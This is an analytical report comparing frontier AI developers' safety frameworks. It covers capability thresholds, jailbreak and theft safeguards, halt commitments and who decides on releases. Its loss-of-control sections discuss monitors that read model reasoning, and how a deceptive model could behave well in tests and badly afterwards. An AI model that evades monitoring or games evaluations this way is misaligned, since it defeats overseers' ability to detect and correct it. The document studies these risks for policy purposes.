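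The number did not settle the matter. The threshold had an explicit factor of two and a worked example, and METR had more evidence than almost all outsiders get, but its conclusion went no further than "plausible". METR reported that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nobody else can repeat the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The number still helped, because METR and Anthropic were disagreeing about a defined quantity rather than a vaguer phrase like "historical rates".

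### How thresholds lost precision

Google DeepMind dropped several details from its framework, including the "2x", between version 2.0, in February 2025, and version 3.0 that September. Stelling and colleagues compared the two. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, version 3.0 replaced mentions of "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" with "uplift in reference scenarios". For cyberattacks, it replaced two thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks with a single definition that had none. In the current version 3.1, a model reaches that threshold when the uplift it gives to major cyberattacks is "sufficient" to add expected harm "at severe scale". This is close to circular, because it defines sufficient uplift as uplift that leads to severe harm, and the assessor is trying to find out whether the uplift would lead to severe harm.

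Google DeepMind (2025), however, wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment. This reasoning has some merit, because a model might explain laboratory protocols very well without making an attack any likelier, and a threshold defined by harm would not apply to that model. But the company replaced a condition that outsiders could have examined with one that mostly only it can judge. Version 3.1 partly answers SaferAI's complaint that Google DeepMind had too few gradations by adding a lower tier for some risks, the Tracked Capability Levels, but this tier has no numbers either.

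xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. In July, between the two versions, the company released Grok 4, which performed above the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. This sequence doesn't establish why xAI removed the thresholds, and the draft wasn't binding. But for one month outsiders could check a released model against xAI's written thresholds and see that it exceeded them, a check the final framework doesn't allow.

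Revisions can also add precision, as Anthropic's changes to its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons did. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may loosen a threshold because it has learned that the old one was badly calibrated. They object that xAI and Google DeepMind didn't clearly justify their changes, so readers can't tell whether the companies were applying what they had learned or retreating from a commitment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would modify the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. He also expects developers to respond to an obviously risky model even if it technically fell short of a threshold. If he is right, the exact wording of the thresholds matters less than it appears to.

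### Is it too early for numbers?

The companies' main defence is that the science can't yet support precise thresholds, and that false precision would be worse than an honest judgment. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing.

Anthropic's experience is the best evidence that measurable thresholds are hard to set. Its first policy, in 2023, called for a safety margin of a sixfold scale-up between the models it tested and the point of danger. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead, and it dropped the figure. Anthropic also decided that the abilities described in its original threshold for models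 that can copy themselves and survive on their own did not call for the stronger safeguards they were supposed to trigger.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based evaluations for automated research have "saturated", meaning that models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. If Anthropic's policy had used a score on one of those tests as the threshold, the company would have had to either keep an obsolete threshold or change it just as a model passed it. A published cut-off of 80% can also suggest that 79% is safe, even though it is uncertain how the test relates to real attacks.

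But leaving out the number moves the uncertainty into a judgment that outsiders find harder to inspect. By February 2026, Anthropic was writing that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its risk report that month concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

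Stelling and colleagues draw a distinction that can help test the companies' defence. In an *adoption problem*, good practices exist but companies don't use them; in an *innovation problem*, nobody has invented the practices yet. The researchers compare the median score with the peer ceiling, the score a framework would get if it combined the best existing provisions. For governance, the median is 20% and the ceiling is 75%, so companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from each other. For risk analysis, which includes tolerances and thresholds, the median is 17% and the ceiling is only 28%. The researchers cautiously suggest that this may be an innovation problem, which would support the companies' defence.

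G42's security score suggests that the published ceiling of 28% is probably too low, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. A low ceiling could also mean either that no company is able to adopt a practice or that none has chosen to. The defence differs for each of the things the category includes.

A company can state a risk tolerance without any new science. It has to decide what chance of a given disaster it would accept, as other dangerous industries do. Estimating whether a model meets that tolerance is much harder, and a company might reasonably worry about publishing a limit when it can't measure whether its models stay within it. But publishing even a very imprecise limit would let others see if the company later relaxed it, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues want explicit tolerances.

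Some companies have also set numerical capability thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic have them for AI research, and Google DeepMind had them for AI research and cyberattacks before removing them. Those numbers may not have been good ones, and Anthropic's sixfold margin is a reason for caution. But a company could commit in advance to a trial's size, comparison group and cut-off, and to what it will do if the result is unclear, without claiming to know how many deaths a 15-point gap implies.

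The strongest defence of leaving thresholds unquantified is that nobody seems to have a reliable method for converting a test result into a probability of catastrophe. No company scored above 50% on justifying that its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below its tolerance. This is a good reason to treat any single number as provisional, but a weaker reason to have none. Anthropic partly concedes this in its current policy, writing that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds that would trigger less demanding precautions.

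## Do the frameworks say how good the safeguards must be?

Some frameworks describe in words how good the safeguards must be for some risks, but they almost never give a number. A company that promises to hold a model back until its safeguards are good enough has committed to very little if it can decide afterwards what "good enough" means.

Stelling and colleagues score a company's safeguards separately from its standard for how good those safeguards must be, and a company can do well on one without the other. Amazon devotes nearly three pages of its framework to security and names the encryption standards it uses, which earned it the highest score for security measures, 74%. But an outsider can't tell from a list of measures which attackers they would stop, or how reliably.

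The reviewers looked for standards covering theft of the model, misuse by its users, and loss of control over the model. These are their scores for four of the companies. The theft and misuse scores are for standards described in words.

| Company | Theft | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 75% | 50% |

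### Security against theft

Weak security can undo the protections against misuse, because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters, monitoring or account bans. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that the thief could also remove the safeguards built into the weights and distribute the modified model widely.

The usual scale comes from RAND, an American research institute, where Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers a system could probably keep out. The table lists the levels as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them, with the capability thresholds that Google DeepMind assigned to each level in version 3.0 of its framework, the version that Stelling and colleagues scored.

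| RAND level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Google DeepMind's thresholds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Acceleration of AI research |
| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations | Full automation of AI research |
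| 5 | The top cyber-capable institutions, in most of their top-priority operations | None |

Google DeepMind scored 50% for quantifying its security standards, and only one other company scored above 0%. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, which count as partly quantitative because they describe some attackers in numbers. The level 2 attacker, for example, is roughly one skilled person with several weeks and a budget of up to $10,000. But RAND doesn't quantify how "likely" a system must be to stop an attacker, and Google DeepMind promises only security "generally aligned" with each level. For full automation of AI research, Google DeepMind recommends level 4 but says the whole field must take this on.

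Google DeepMind also explains each pairing, so outsiders can challenge its reasoning. For weapons of mass destruction, it argues that the people a model would help most have few resources and probably couldn't get past level 2 security. This argument is less convincing because a crime syndicate could get past level 2 and leak the weights to those people. Google DeepMind accepts that a leak could be highly damaging.

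G42 wrote its own four security levels. Once a model crosses its threshold for biological threats or cyberattacks, it must be "highly unlikely" that any malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, could obtain the weights. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for setting this standard, although they wanted to know what "highly unlikely" meant, and 10% for evidence that its security measures would meet it. Taken literally, the requirement is much tougher than Google DeepMind's for similar dangers. It may also be tougher than G42 intended, since it is only the second of the four levels. Levels 3 and 4 have nearly the same goal as each other, which is to resist concerted attempts, with support from state programs, to steal the weights.

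OpenAI gets 10% even though its framework lists detailed controls. For models with High capability, the framework calls for multi-factor authentication, encryption and independent audits, among other things, but it doesn't name the attackers these controls should stop. An auditor could confirm that every control was in place and still not know whether an organised crime group could steal the model.

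### Protection against misuse

OpenAI did best here because its framework gives three targets for safeguards against malicious users. The first is that these users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its refusals). The second is that monitors catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. The third is that OpenAI gives access only to people who won't use the model maliciously. The safeguards can rely on one or more of these, but together they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

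OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what that phrase means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible, but found that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Other companies were even vaguer. Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but did not define "moderate". The Future of Life Institute found that xAI listed safeguards such as input filters but did not connect them to its thresholds.

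No company scored above 10% for setting a quantitative standard for its safeguards against misuse. OpenAI got 10% for wanting monitors with "a high recall rate", meaning that they catch a large share of harmful behaviour. OpenAI also says in its framework that it identifies "an efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so it may have numbers that it doesn't publish.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that a measurable standard might require jailbreaks to succeed less than 1% of the time. Even that would need more detail, because attackers can try again. In a November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have only about a 7% chance of success, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. By the same arithmetic, a 1% success rate would give someone with 100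 attempts a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a company may ban them before their hundredth attempt. But a company could meet a 1% standard and still fail to stop a patient attacker if the standard doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

### Protection against loss of control

Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for standards on loss of control. OpenAI's 50% was the highest score. It lists five claims, at least one of which should cover each plausible route to severe harm:

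- The model isn't capable of carrying out the harmful task on its own.
- It consistently applies human values, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions, and the instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems reliably detect and prevent harmful actions.
- It lacks the access it would need to cause the harm.

Stelling and colleagues regard these as goals for behaviour rather than measurable thresholds. On values, for example, OpenAI asks for "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception but doesn't specify how few would be sufficient. Incapacity is probably the easiest of the five claims to demonstrate, but companies can rely on it less as models become more capable.

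Google DeepMind's approach has a similar limit. It would use an automated monitor to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Google DeepMind says only that "additional mitigations may be warranted" once a model can reason effectively in ways the monitor can't follow, and that researchers are still developing those mitigations.

The companies have a better excuse for being vague about safeguards against deceptive models than about safeguards against theft. A deceptive model could behave well during a test and badly afterwards, so a good test result may not prove much. Meta acknowledges in its framework that deception could make evaluation results less reliable.

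### Would the safeguards be enough?

No company shows in advance that its safeguard standards would keep the residual risk within its risk tolerance, and most have no usable tolerance. Stelling and colleagues' example of a tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of economic damage above $500 million.

Google DeepMind came closest to making the connection, with 50%, because it describes what would go into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, including how much the safeguards reduce the risk and how widely the company will release the model. But Google DeepMind appears to write the safety case after assessing a model's capabilities, so outsiders can't check beforehand whether the standard is high enough.

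*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that companies can already analyse residual risk for frontier AI. In other safety-critical industries, developers document everything they have done about a risk they cannot eliminate through design, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will tolerate an average of two deaths a year from people who use its model to build weapons. It estimates that 50 people a year will make a serious attempt to get such help and that 2% of them will defeat the safeguards. Each success has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack, and an attack would kill 1,000 people. The residual risk is

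50 × 0.02 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 death a year on average,

so the safeguards pass. In the table, the safeguards stay exactly as good, and one other assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Average deaths a year | Within the tolerance of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 1 | Yes |
| 200 people try each year | 4 | No |
| 1 success in 100 leads to an attack | 10 | No |
| 1 success in 10,000 leads to an attack | 0.1 | Yes |
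| An attack kills 5,000 people | 5 | No |

The company can roughly check the 2% figure by paying experts to try to break the safeguards. It has much less evidence about the chance that a success leads to an attack, and two sensible people could easily disagree about that by a factor of ten.

Running the same calculation backwards gives a standard for the safeguards. With the original estimates, at most 4% of attackers may defeat them, because 2 ÷ (50 × 0.001 × 1,000) = 0.04. With 200 attackers instead of 50, the limit falls to 1%. With 50 attackers but 1 success in 100 leading to an attack, the limit is 0.4%. If a company published its limit and the estimates behind it, outsiders could test the safeguards against the limit and debate the estimates separately.

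The calculation should also include the security standard. If someone steals the weights and publishes them, the safeguards no longer stop anyone, and the average rises to 50 deaths a year even if no more people try. A 1% yearly chance of such a theft brings the overall average to about 1.5 deaths, which the company would accept, but a 5% chance brings it to about 3.5, which is too high. On these numbers, the company must keep the yearly chance of theft below about 2%, and no one can tell from a phrase like "highly unlikely" whether it has.

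### Leaving the standard for later

Some gaps in the frameworks are deliberate. Some companies promise to develop safeguards for more dangerous models later instead of naming them now, which Stelling and colleagues call *deferred specification*. In the versions they scored, Anthropic had no standard for ASL-4, its next safety level (it has since changed its approach to future security standards). G42 left the measures for its top level "to be defined", and OpenAI hadn't specified the safeguards that a model with Critical capability would need.

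Companies have a reasonable case for waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards whose real-world effectiveness is uncertain, and models and attack methods keep changing. A measure that a company committed to two years ago might be useless today, and the company would have to waste effort on it or break its word. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for not listing firm security measures, saying it expects them "to evolve substantially". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

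This is a good reason to leave the measures open, but a weaker one to leave the standard open. Google DeepMind can swap one security measure for another and still aim at RAND level 3. OpenAI's framework had neither measures nor a standard for Critical models, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was on track to be ready, or notice if it settled for less than it would once have demanded.

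Waiting is especially risky for security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. A company that learns it needs these protections only after the model exists will not have them in time. In *Security*, an undated talk, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Companies don't publish their levels, so this is one person's guess, but it suggests that level 4 would need a long head start.

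OpenAI's experience with Astra illustrates the risk of deferral. In April 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical capability. On 7 August 2026, it announced that Astra might already have reached that level. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

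OpenAI did set new requirements in the meantime. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for code that models write, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. The monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step as it generates text. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company might well have been unable to specify such a system in 2025, which supports the case for waiting. It also adopted a clear rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm.

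But OpenAI's August account contains no figure for how much dangerous activity the monitoring must catch. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something, so a system that missed half of all dangerous activity could still meet the target. OpenAI also says that the new requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. That is some evidence that it didn't just choose what was convenient, but outsiders have no earlier standard for judging whether it did enough.

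## Do the companies promise to stop, and who would decide?

Most of the companies promise not to release a dangerous model until its safeguards are good enough. Their promises to stop building such a model are weaker and usually apply only at a higher level of danger. At most of the leading companies, the final decision belongs to executives who would also have to answer for the cost of a delay.

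Stelling and colleagues scored companies' policies on pausing development until safeguards are good enough. Four companies got 50%, the highest score any company received, and most of the others got 25% or below. The best policies had important gaps, and most of the rest contained little detail. Discretionary language is a large part of the problem. Stelling and colleagues point out that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to decisions as serious as pausing development.

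Even a firm promise like "We will stop" commits a company to little if the company alone decides when the condition for stopping is met, or if it can lift the halt by writing a plan.

### What would stop, and what would restart it

The table gives the main terms for seven companies. OpenAI and Meta each have two rows because they respond differently to different levels of danger.

| Company and version | What triggers a halt | What stops | How firm the wording is | What lets work resume |
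|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High capability | Release | Will not deploy | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Critical capability | Development | "Halt" | Specifying safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | High risk | Release | "Only if" | Validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
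| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Critical risk | Release and development | "Only if" | For release, the same as above; for development, risk "within acceptable levels" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 2026 | A critical capability level | Release | Will release only after approval | A governance body accepts the safety case |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and release | "Will pause" | Safeguards that have caught up with the risk |
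| Amazon, February 2025 | A critical capability threshold | Release | Will not deploy | Appropriate safeguards |
| xAI, August 2025 | A running system makes a catastrophe materially more likely | A system already in use | Would shut it down temporarily | A more targeted response |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | High risk, judged partly against competitors | Development | Will consider a pause | Depends partly on competitors |

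OpenAI makes the most explicit link between a capability threshold and a halt in development. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under its framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in any of them, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

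On its own, the instruction to halt until the standard is "specified" allows OpenAI to restart development once it has written the standard down, whether or not the model meets it. Another passage mostly prevents this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model. A company that followed both passages would stop, write the standard and meet it before continuing. But OpenAI writes the standard itself, at a time when a stricter one would prolong the halt.

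The clause also doesn't define "further development", which could cover all training of the model or only training that makes it more capable. This question arose in practice with Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that some training and evaluations of the model met its new security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, two days after OpenAI confirmed the model's Critical rating. The release doesn't by itself breach the framework, because OpenAI had never promised to shelve a Critical model permanently. But readers could not rely on "halt further development" to mean that all work on the model would stop.

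A halt in development also requires somebody to test the model during development. OpenAI's standard tests come before deployment, but the company says it will select an earlier checkpoint to test if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. Its internal advisers also keep "discretion over when to request" deeper tests of models that may be close to Critical. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce experts, but it makes a firm halt depend on a discretionary test.

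In its newer framework, written for legal compliance, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This seems to imply that a model with unacceptable risk could not be approved for either, but OpenAI explicitly prohibits only deployment.

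Microsoft's promise is the firmest of the group and covers both development and release. But it applies only when Microsoft "cannot sufficiently mitigate" a risk, a phrase as ambiguous as "cannot be applied" in the Seoul pledge. Amazon's promise not to deploy is also firm, but it doesn't cover training.

xAI's provision concerns a system that people are already using. That is unusual, and it fills a gap in the Seoul pledge, which doesn't mention withdrawing a model. But it applies when a catastrophe already looks more likely, and a halt commitment is supposed to work before then. xAI has updated its framework since August 2025, so the current wording may differ.

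OpenAI is less definite about models it has already released. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, OpenAI will "validate the information being received" and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The review could lead OpenAI to withdraw the model, but OpenAI doesn't promise that, and it sets no deadline for finishing the review.

Some smaller developers have more carefully designed conditions. G42's framework requires it to restrict deployment if it can't reach the required level of protection against misuse, and to pause development of the model's capabilities if it can't reach the required level of security. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised in 2024 to halt development if its models passed certain coding benchmarks before it had tests for dangerous capabilities ready. That trigger is easy to check because the company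 either has the tests or doesn't. Naver's condition concerns deployment. These promises have required little sacrifice so far, since none of the three companies is close to the frontier.

### Why companies promise more about release than about training

METR counts nine frameworks with a promise to halt deployment and eight with a promise to halt development. The deployment promises apply sooner. Under OpenAI's framework, the company restricts a model's release once it reaches the High level, but stops development only if it reaches Critical. Meta's framework is similar, while Amazon promises to hold back release but not to stop development.

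Part of the reason is that a release is a single event with a date, so a company can require somebody to sign off on it. Training is harder to pin down because it continues after the first long run, as engineers adjust the model's behaviour, connect it to tools and use it to help build its successor. It isn't obvious which of these activities a halt should cover.

Some safeguards also come from training. OpenAI's list of possible protections includes teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests and removing specific dangerous knowledge from it. A company that stopped all training could not do either. A workable halt therefore has to separate training that makes a model more capable from training that makes it safer, even though the same run can do both.

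Stopping training also hurts a company more than delaying a release does. A company that delays a release loses some months of revenue from one model, but it can use those months to improve the model or start on the next one. If it stops training, it falls behind on its later models as well. So it makes sense that executives promise to delay a release at a lower level of danger than they promise to stop training.

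The cheaper promise leaves out the people and AI agents who use a model inside the company. OpenAI's guidelines for High capability show how the protections vary:

| High capability | Protections that OpenAI's guidelines specify |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment |
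| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

A *misaligned* model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The third row is the most surprising because the guidelines name only security controls there. The worry about self-improvement is that a company will use a model to speed up its own research, so most of the danger comes from internal use. OpenAI explains that this threshold is an early milestone, by which it needs to have made progress on the protections a Critical model would require. That is reasonable if the company notices the move from one level to the next.

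Outsiders may also test a model too late to influence its internal use. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed when its external tests took place relative to internal deployment. Those tests finished only "after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI deserves some credit for the disclosure, since nobody can make the same criticism of companies that don't disclose the timing. The Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins.

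Halting release doesn't prevent theft either. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance per year (an invented number) of stealing a model's weights. If the company withholds the model for six months while it works on safeguards, there is still a 1% chance that somebody steals it. Stopping training doesn't change that figure, because the weights are still on the company's servers. Only better security or deleting the weights would. G42's pairing of security with a pause in development makes sense because a company shouldn't make a model more valuable to thieves while it can't protect it.

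In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. This would be a significant change from most current frameworks, under which work continues until somebody establishes that a model has crossed a threshold, because work would stop unless somebody had made the case for continuing. So far the proposal is a set of initial guidelines, and OpenAI says it is still working on a framework to codify them.

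### Have the promises to pause become weaker?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that pledges to pause unilaterally, whether or not competitors did, had been "weakened or voided." Anthropic drew the sharpest criticism for removing its pledge. The claims about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are partly right, but those companies' changes differ considerably.

OpenAI's 2025 framework still contains an instruction to halt development of a Critical model. One reviewer objected to a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, but that clause concerns how strong the safeguards must be.

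OpenAI also loosened its condition for avoiding or ending a halt, which matters at least as much. Under its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI scored a model's risk after safeguards. It could release the model only if the score was medium or lower, and develop it further only if the score was high or lower. Version 2 retains the promise to stop but replaces these limits with a judgment about whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI's reason was technical. The old method involved re-running capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach OpenAI calls "flawed". The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses to answer a test question may still have the dangerous knowledge. But OpenAI removed the fixed limits along with the faulty test, and a fixed limit is easier to enforce than a judgment about what is sufficient.

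**Google DeepMind.** Google DeepMind's commitment to pause has weakened, and one reviewer concluded that the company had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. In May 2024, the company wrote that if a model reached a warning level before the right safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or introduce additional protocols. By February 2025, it wrote that its response "may" involve a hold. The passage METR quoted in December 2025 is about when to continue.

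However, "voided" suggests a stronger promise than Google DeepMind originally made. Even in 2024, it could choose additional protocols, such as more precise tests, instead of pausing. It has since extended its safety reviews to some internal deployments, a change the Institute listed as an improvement. Google DeepMind's process for deciding whether to continue is now broader, but with a weaker presumption that it will stop.

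**Meta.** The Institute's reviewer said that Meta had also gone back on its pause commitments when it revised its framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on 8 April, called the revised framework "significantly updated and more rigorous".

Meta's earlier framework, adopted in February 2025 (Meta, 2025), used risk assessments to determine who could access a model and whether to develop it further. It required Meta not to release a model at high risk and to stop developing one at critical risk. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the headings for the same two levels are "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations".

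The text under those headings is stricter than the headings suggest. Meta will release a high-risk or critical-risk model only if it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to that of a model rated moderate or lower. It now defines a moderate model as one that shows relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute to any of Meta's threat scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how a catastrophe could happen. This is an improvement on the earlier framework, which Stelling and colleagues criticised for leaving "moderate" undefined.

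The text gives two different tests for whether Meta can continue developing a critical-risk model. The table of risk thresholds allows work to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", without specifying what is acceptable. Two pages later, Meta says it will continue only once its risk assessments are complete and validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The second test stops development by default, much as the old framework did, but the first would let Meta continue if it decided that a risk well above moderate was acceptable. A company under pressure to launch would have a reason to rely on the first test.

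Meta also changed what counts as critical. A model now reaches this level if continuing to develop it, for example during training or while engineers build tools around it, could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. A model also reaches it if releasing the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. This second criterion includes new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". This is one of the better provisions in any framework, because it treats not understanding a risk as a reason for caution. The new framework also adds loss of control as a type of risk, and Meta acknowledges that this risk may be just as likely when a model is only used internally.

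Meta would halt work on a critical-risk model partly through security, by limiting access to its weights to too few people for ordinary development to continue. Meta describes these security measures as "functionally incompatible with continued active development". This is more practical than an abstract order to stop because it removes the access engineers need to keep training the model.

Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical-risk model only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its promise for high-risk models has no such qualification, so the weaker wording applies to the models Meta considers most dangerous. If tight security would halt development, a manager could argue that the halt is not commercially practicable.

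Meta's revision would help a careful company make better decisions about when to stop, but it also gives a company that is reluctant to stop more room to continue. The reviewer was right that the promise became weaker, because a plain instruction to stop is harder to argue with than a condition for going ahead. The change is smaller than the new headings suggest, though, since the old framework also let work resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards.

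Some company leaders have also supported a coordinated pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. Their support depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company committed to pausing first. The proposals also didn't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide, so they don't fill the gaps in the companies' own frameworks.

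### Who makes the decision?

OpenAI describes its decision-making in more detail than most companies do. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and the planned safeguards. The group can recommend releasing the model, ask for more evidence, or recommend changes if it finds the safeguards insufficient. It "will strive" to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

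The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including decisions to accept any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can act without the group, and OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

OpenAI's board sits above the leadership and "may reverse a decision" where necessary, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. This is more power than many companies give their boards in writing. But it works only if the directors find out in time, and OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", which does not guarantee notice before every launch. A reversal is also much less effective after a release, particularly if the company has published the model's weights.

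Changes to the framework go through the same decision-making process, after the advisory group reviews them and makes a recommendation. The person who can overrule the group's advice on a launch can therefore also approve changes to the rules on which that advice was based, subject to the board.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, have made the final decisions together. Including someone with a specific duty to the policy is an advantage. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to document a position resembling an executive risk officer, the senior manager responsible for risk in other industries. Anthropic scored highest for governance, at 49%, ahead of G42 at 38% and OpenAI at 35%.

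Under Meta's framework, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level. According to one passage, either can request more tests, require better safeguards or approve deployment, but according to another, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director, so the director probably couldn't block a launch that the officer wanted. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance, but the Future of Life Institute criticised the framework for giving the board no power over deployment decisions.

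Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an "appropriate" governance function without naming it, so outsiders can't tell whether the people deciding are independent of the people who want to launch. Google has internal bodies that could do the job, and it might have good reasons for not committing to one in a public document. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 11% for governance, the third-lowest score of the twelve.

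Naver goes furthest in taking the decision away from management. A working group chooses which concerns to raise, and the board or its risk management committee decides what to do about them. But directors can't act on a concern that the working group doesn't pass on. xAI is at the other extreme. According to the Future of Life Institute, it has no defined decision-making authority and no advisory, audit or oversight body, which leaves its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

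### Why a promise to halt needs someone to enforce it

A calculation with invented numbers shows why executives may find it hard to keep the promise. Suppose that releasing a model before its safeguards are ready carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage, which makes the expected damage $100 million. Waiting until the safeguards are ready would cost the company $50 million in lost revenue, so waiting is clearly better for society as a whole.

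But the company wouldn't pay for all of that damage. If the most it could lose is $10 billion, its own expected loss from releasing the model is only $10 million, and waiting costs five times as much. An executive who considered only the company's finances would release the model, even with perfect information about the risk. In practice, the information is poor, and commercial pressure makes the problem worse because the lost revenue is certain and a rival's launch is visible, while the risk of disaster is an estimate that people can always dispute.

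A commitment to halt makes a difference when it gives the power to halt to somebody who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. Executives do care about more than money, and many have spoken seriously about the dangers, but a commitment that relies on their concern adds little to it. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about independent oversight, which in other high-risk industries helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

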